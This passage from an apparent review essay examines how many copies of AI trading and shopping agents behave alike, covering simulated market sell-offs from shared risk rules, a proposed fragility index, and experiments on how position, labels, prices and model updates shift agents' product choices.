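Kohli's main finding is that this similarity of views does not drive market-wide selling. Kohli measures how far the agents' own trading pushes down the average stock over five days in the worst 1 percent of cases. The fall was 0.6 percent when agents managed 1 percent of the market, 1.4 percent when they managed 5 percent, and 2.2 percent when they managed 15 percent. Moving from fully independent views to a single provider hardly changed the fall.

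An agent that prefers one stock usually sells another to buy it. When many agents share the same preference, individual prices move a lot, but purchases and sales roughly cancel across the market. The risk rules, by contrast, make agents sell everything at once.

Sales under the volatility rule are especially synchronised because of how Kohli sets the targets. A client with 60 percent of their money in shares has a volatility target of 12 percent a year, and one with 30 percent in shares has a target of 6 percent. The second portfolio is also about half as volatile, so both reach their targets when stock market volatility is about 20 percent. All clients with this rule therefore start to sell at nearly the same moment, whatever their appetite for risk. Real platforms may well use more varied settings, in which case the model exaggerates the problem.

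Kohli also tested the effect of speed by comparing the agents with a traditional automated adviser that has the same views but reviews each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The faster agents caused worst-case falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the adviser did.

Selling can also cause more selling. If each fall of 1 percent leads agents to sell enough to cause a further fall of κ percent, the total fall is 1/(1 − κ) times the original, the same multiplier as in Nagaraj and Lee's fleet model. Here κ was only about 0.06 even when every agent had a risk rule, when agents managed 20 percent of the market and when prices reacted in direct proportion to trades. At that value, the total fall is about 6 percent larger than the original. The agents sold together mostly because they saw the same volatility, rather than because some agents' sales triggered others'.

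The conclusion about concentration holds only when the agents' views are about which stocks to prefer. When Kohli fed a false pessimistic view to one provider's agents for five days, the market fell by up to 1.05 percent if that provider served 80 percent of clients, and by 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent. When the false view reached all providers, the market fell by about 1.2 percent regardless of how clients were divided among them.

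Kohli also replayed historical crashes with agents holding 10 percent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall of about 40 percent by 8.6 percentage points. In the 2008 replay, they made the final low slightly shallower because they sold early and had started buying again before the market reached the bottom.

### Staggering the sales

The table shows how several measures changed the worst-case fall when agents managed 5 percent of the market.

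| Measure | Change in worst-case fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| Trades spread over 5 days | −24% |
| Trades spread over 10 days | −36% |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% |
| Cap on agents' daily trading when it is heavy | −35% |
| 5-day trades, varied settings and the cap together | −63% |

Staggering trades alone therefore achieves much less than the 63 percent reduction that Kohli reports for the three measures combined. The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and the reduction stayed between 59 and 70 percent under 14 alternative assumptions about the market.

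The most effective way to reduce the fall depends on which rule the agents use. When all agents used the volatility rule, varying its settings cut the fall by 65 percent, while spreading trades over five days cut it by 19 percent. When all agents used the loss rule, spreading out trades cut the fall by 34 percent, but varying the settings had no clear effect. Kohli explains that clients with different amounts in shares already reach the loss limit at different times.

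Randomness helped only when it was added in the right place. Adding independent noise to the agents' views left their shared risk rules unchanged and caused a lot of needless trading. At the highest level of noise, the worst-case fall was 12 percent larger and clients lost the equivalent of about 2.3 percent a year.

### A warning index

Kohli also proposes a fragility index that regulators could calculate without seeing individual portfolios:

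index = 10,000 × Yσ√s / (1 − κ)

Y measures how strongly trades move prices, σ is the market's daily volatility, and s is the standard deviation of the agents' combined daily trading, as a share of market volume. Because of the square root, quadrupling s only doubles the index.

To test the index, Kohli generated 240 simulated economies with different settings, calculated the index from the first half of each, and used it to predict the worst-case fall in the second half. Kohli fitted the relationship on 160 economies and tested it on the other 80, where the index explained 56 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the fall. The agents' share of the market explained 23 percent, and provider concentration explained practically none. Leaving out κ made no difference.

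The forecasts were still fairly rough, with an average error of 0.39 percentage points when the median fall was 0.87 percent. All 240 economies also came from the same model as the formula, so the test shows that the index works across different settings of that model, but not that it would work in a real market.

### What real trading data could settle

In all three studies, agents could behave well in ordinary conditions and then fail together when something they shared changed. The trigger was a colour label for Hansen and Lee, false commentary for Ross and colleagues, and high volatility for Kohli. In Kohli's simulations, agents managing 15 percent of the market raised its overall volatility only from 19.5 to 19.7 percent, so a regulator watching that figure would have seen almost no change. Kohli agrees with Ross and colleagues that using more providers gives little protection against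 a shared shock, although Kohli's model takes its correlation between providers from their study.

None of the studies uses records of real agents' trades, which Kohli says do not yet exist at scale. The easiest claim to check would be the one about the effective number of decision-makers. If each client's daily trade is scaled to have mean zero and variance one, and S is the daily sum over N clients, the effective number is N² divided by the average of S² across days. Trading platforms could supply encrypted totals without revealing any client's trades. With a year of data, the standard error would be about 9 percent if the days were independent. But only two or three days in a year fall in the worst 1 percent, so the estimate would mostly describe ordinary trading.

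Researchers also can't tell from totals why agents traded alike. They would need to know which model and version produced each order, what text the agent had received, and whether a risk rule had triggered the trade. Hansen and Lee note that herding among human traders is hard to distinguish from private information that happens to coincide. Agents' prompts can be recorded, however, so a researcher could test whether an agent was responding to other traders by running the same prompt again without their actions and checking whether the order changes.

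To isolate the effect of shared information, researchers would have to compare copies of one model that received a news item with copies that did not. To isolate the effect of the risk rules, they could compare accounts with the same model and news but different volatility limits, on days when volatility crosses only one of the limits. These comparisons would be most informative during a sharp fall in the market, so platforms would have to start keeping the necessary records before one occurs.

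## Shopping agents choosing among the same products

Shopping agents usually don't affect one another the way traders or drivers do. If 1,000 agents buy toothpaste from a well-stocked online store, no agent's purchase changes what the others can buy, so forecasting total demand only requires adding up their expected purchases. If one agent picks a given brand with probability 0.3, 1,000 copies shopping for similar users should buy about 300 tubes of it. But users often differ, and the model or the products on sale can change after the probability is measured.

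### When one individual can stand for many

Many economic models treat all consumers as one "representative individual", whose choices match the combined choices of everyone in the group. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that this is unjustified and usually misleading. Theorems from the 1970s by Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu show that a group is certain to share only a few properties of the textbook consumer. Its total demand changes smoothly with prices, depends only on relative prices and respects the group's overall budget. But a group can choose x over y in one situation and y over x in another, which a textbook consumer never does.

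Even if a representative individual matches the group's choices today, it may react differently from the group when prices or policy change. It can also prefer one outcome when everyone in the group prefers the other, so it is a poor guide to whether people are better off.

The conditions that rule out these problems are very restrictive. One of Kirman's examples requires everyone to have the same tastes and to divide their spending among goods in the same proportions at every income. Jackson and Yariv show in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a representative whose preferences have the same structure as the group's exists only if, among other things, each person's utility is linear in what they receive.

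Copies of one model may not meet such conditions, even though they share the same weights. Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that the negative result can hold even when everyone has identical tastes, if people own different amounts and divide their spending among goods differently as they get richer. Copies that shop for users with different budgets are in much the same position.

### One rule, two budgets

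Suppose 1,000 copies all follow the rule "buy the best headphones the user can afford." Half of the users have $60 and half have $200, so the average budget is $130.

| Headphones | Price | Sales predicted from the average user | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $40 | 0 | 500 |
| Mid-range | $100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Premium | $180 | 0 | 500 |

The average user would buy the mid-range model, which nobody actually buys. Predicted spending is $100 per user instead of $110, close enough that checking total revenue would not reveal the problem. The forecast is also wrong about price changes. If the premium model's price drops to $125, the average user switches to it and its predicted sales rise from 0 to 1,000, but actual sales stay at 500.

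As in any mixed population, researchers can correct for this by measuring the agent's response for each kind of user and weighting it by the share of users of that kind. Averaging the users before measuring the response is the same mistake as averaging the response curves of agents with different numbers of contacts. The measurement is easy because a researcher can change only the budget in the prompt. The weights have to come from data about the users.

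In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) expect agents' demand to be less varied than people's, although user profiles and differences between models can restore some variety. They also cite evidence that models follow assigned personas inconsistently, especially when the personas have uncommon preferences. If agents treat unusual users like typical ones, a forecast based on one agent's choices becomes more accurate, but only because the agents serve those users badly.

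### A simulated store

The main evidence on what copies buy is *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues. They built a mock online store that shows eight products in two rows of four, in categories ranging from toothpaste to washing machines. An agent sees a screenshot and puts one product in the cart. In the prompt, they tell the agent that the user has no particular requirements and ask for something that would suit "a typical person".

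To measure market shares, the researchers ran each category 1,000 times with the products in random positions. Purchases often concentrated on a few products, and the agents never bought some of the others. Different models favoured different products. This concentration was not herding, because each agent shopped alone.

A second experiment also varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels at random. The researchers then fitted a standard choice model, in which an agent picks product j with probability

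P(j) = e^(U_j) / Σ_k e^(U_k)

where U_j adds up the effects of the product's position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a fixed appeal of its own. They fitted it to three models from 2025, using between 3,700 and 4,000 shopping trips for each, and then repeated the test with a plain text list instead of a screenshot. The table shows how each change affects a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time.

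| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label, screenshot | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| "Overall Pick" label, text list | 58% | 56% | 73% |
| "Sponsored" label, screenshot | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Sponsored" label, text list | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1, screenshot | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Rating higher by 0.1, text list | 23% | 26% | 16% |

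How agents respond therefore depends partly on the format of the page. A forecaster who measured the effect of the "Overall Pick" label with agents that view screenshots would badly underestimate its effect on agents that read a list.

A product's position strongly affected how often it was chosen, but the best position depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third column. Telling Claude and GPT-4.1 to ignore position made no significant difference when they used screenshots.

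Shuffling the products in a test can hide how much their order matters in a real store. If eight products are identical, the fitted model for Claude's text list gives the first one 30 percent of sales and the last one 4 percent. Shuffling the list separately for each agent would give each product 12.5 percent. But if the store shows all 1,000 copies the same order and changes it daily, a product's share of sales varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, compared with 1 point if each agent saw its own order. The effective number of copies is then about 18, meaning that about 18 independent agents would produce the same variation.

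Instructions from the user can change the choices just as much. Suppose GPT-4.1 compares two products on a screenshot that are identical except that one costs 20 percent more and has a rating 0.1 higher. When prompted to ignore position, GPT-4.1 picks the more expensive product 64 percent of the time, according to the fitted model. Adding one sentence to the prompt describing the user as price sensitive lowers that to 22 percent.

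The models in these tests are now old, and newer models quickly stopped making some of their mistakes. When eight products were identical except that one cost 1 percent less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the cheaper one 64 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 0.5 percent. But in a later version of the study that included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, Besbes and colleagues still reported the broader patterns of concentrated demand, position effects that differ between models, and similar responses to labels.

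### What a 50 percent choice rate can hide

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, tested a simpler choice between two closely matched products, one of which carried an extra sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." They raised that product's price until agents chose it only half the time. The size of that increase measures how strongly the sentence influences the agents. The study ran 113,472 trials, but its main model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

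In six of the comparisons, agents chose the favoured product at least 95 percent of the time when prices were equal. But the price increase needed to cancel that advantage ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. If sellers raised their prices by 10 percent, some would lose most of these sales and others would keep most of them. Agents' choices at one set of prices therefore aren't enough to predict their choices at another.

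The agents also tended to choose whichever product came first. In a test that shows each of two products first half of the time, an agent that always picks the first option chooses each product 50 percent of the time, so it appears to have no preference. But a thousand copies of that agent would all buy whichever product a store listed first. Llama 3.1 8B's choices depended so heavily on position that Buecheler and colleagues left it out of their comparisons between models.

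### A model update that moved market shares

While Besbes and colleagues were writing up their results, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers reran the market-share test on the new model with the same products, prices and descriptions. The best-selling office lamp changed from TORCHSTAR to SUNMORY, and the best-selling toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Fitbit Versa watch lost 25.1 percentage points of market share, a Kenmore washing machine lost 25.6, and an MROCO mousepad lost 16.5.

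The effect of position changed too. Being in the top row lowered a product's odds of selection by about 7 percent in the preview version but raised them by about 80 percent in the new version. A seller who had studied the preview version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where to appear on the page for the new one.

If all of a store's customers use this model, the update is a common shock to demand. A drop of 25 percentage points means 250 fewer sales per 1,000 purchases, starting on the day the copies switch. If only 30 percent of customers use the model, the drop is 7.5 points. Human shoppers' tastes change too, but they don't normally all change overnight.

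A response function can also become outdated even when the model's name stays the same. Between early August and late September 2025, the increase in a product's odds of being chosen by Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was in the top row grew from about 41 percent to 93 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change over the same period. Forecasters therefore need to repeat a fixed set of test purchases regularly and after every announced update.

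Knowing the users in detail does not remove this problem. *MatrAIx* (2026) gave the same groups of simulated consumers, each with its own persona, to three newer models. The table shows some of the results.

| Outcome | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a paid plan for Notion, a workspace app | 75.8% | 23.2% | 93.9% |
| Hesitated, or worse, at a new price for the game Candy Land | 98.3% | 27.0% | 83.3% |
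| Chose a graduate-level online course | 40.0% | 34.5% | 47.5% |

Each percentage comes from about 1,000 answers, so its standard error is at most 1.6 points, and chance can't explain the large gaps. The two Claude models' choices differed as much as those of models from different companies, so even switching between one company's models could make a forecast wrong. But these agents were playing consumers rather than shopping for real ones, and an agent's own preferences would affect its choices less if it had a precise budget and a list of requirements.

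### Sellers change the products on offer

A forecast can also fail because sellers react to it, or to the sales it correctly predicted. Besbes and colleagues tested one such reaction by giving GPT-4.1 a product's features and the sales figures for all eight products, and asking it to improve the product's title without inventing anything. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 5.6 points with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. About three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, and a few had very large ones. One new mousepad title gained 21.8 points among GPT-4.1 buyers, but only 5.3 among Claude buyers and an insignificant 2.0 among Gemini buyers.

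Only one seller changed its title in each test, and only once. If all eight sellers did the same, they couldn't all gain share, because shares add up to 100 percent. The measured gains therefore show the incentive to rewrite a listing, not what the market would look like after every seller had done so.

Predictions based on the average user can become even less accurate when sellers change their prices. In the headphone example, the premium seller can raise its price from $180 to $200 without losing a customer. The mid-range seller, which sells nothing at $100, can cut its price to $60 and win all 500 users with small budgets. If we ignore production costs, no seller can then earn more by changing its price while the others keep theirs. Average spending rises from $110 to $130. The average user would still buy the mid-range model, now for $60, so the error in predicted spending grows from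 $10 to $70, even though the agents' rule hasn't changed.

The premium seller could also have won everyone's business by charging $60, but it would have earned less, because it has to charge rich and poor users the same price. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) finds a similar trade-off in a theoretical market with three products of different quality. When an AI assistant recommends two products and leaves the choice to the user, the middle-quality seller may give up on users who would pay little so it can keep its price high for the others.

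Prices can rise even when agents choose the best product for every user. In Guo and colleagues' model, people who compare products themselves underweight differences in quality, which holds prices down. Agents weigh those differences fully, so a seller of better products can sometimes charge more. A forecast that combined the agents' choices with the old prices would miss this increase.

Differences among users make sellers' reactions less abrupt. If all 1,000 users have a budget of $130, a seller that charges $130 loses every sale by adding one dollar. If their budgets are spread evenly between $60 and $200, the same increase loses about seven sales. Kirman likewise argued that differences between individuals might help rescue standard economic theory, because a varied group's response can be more regular than the responses of its members.

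If sellers use agents too, a forecaster could measure how those agents set prices and rewrite listings, then compute the buyers' and sellers' responses to each other in turn until neither changes. This is a search for a fixed point, which seemed unnecessary when the forecaster could simply add up purchases.
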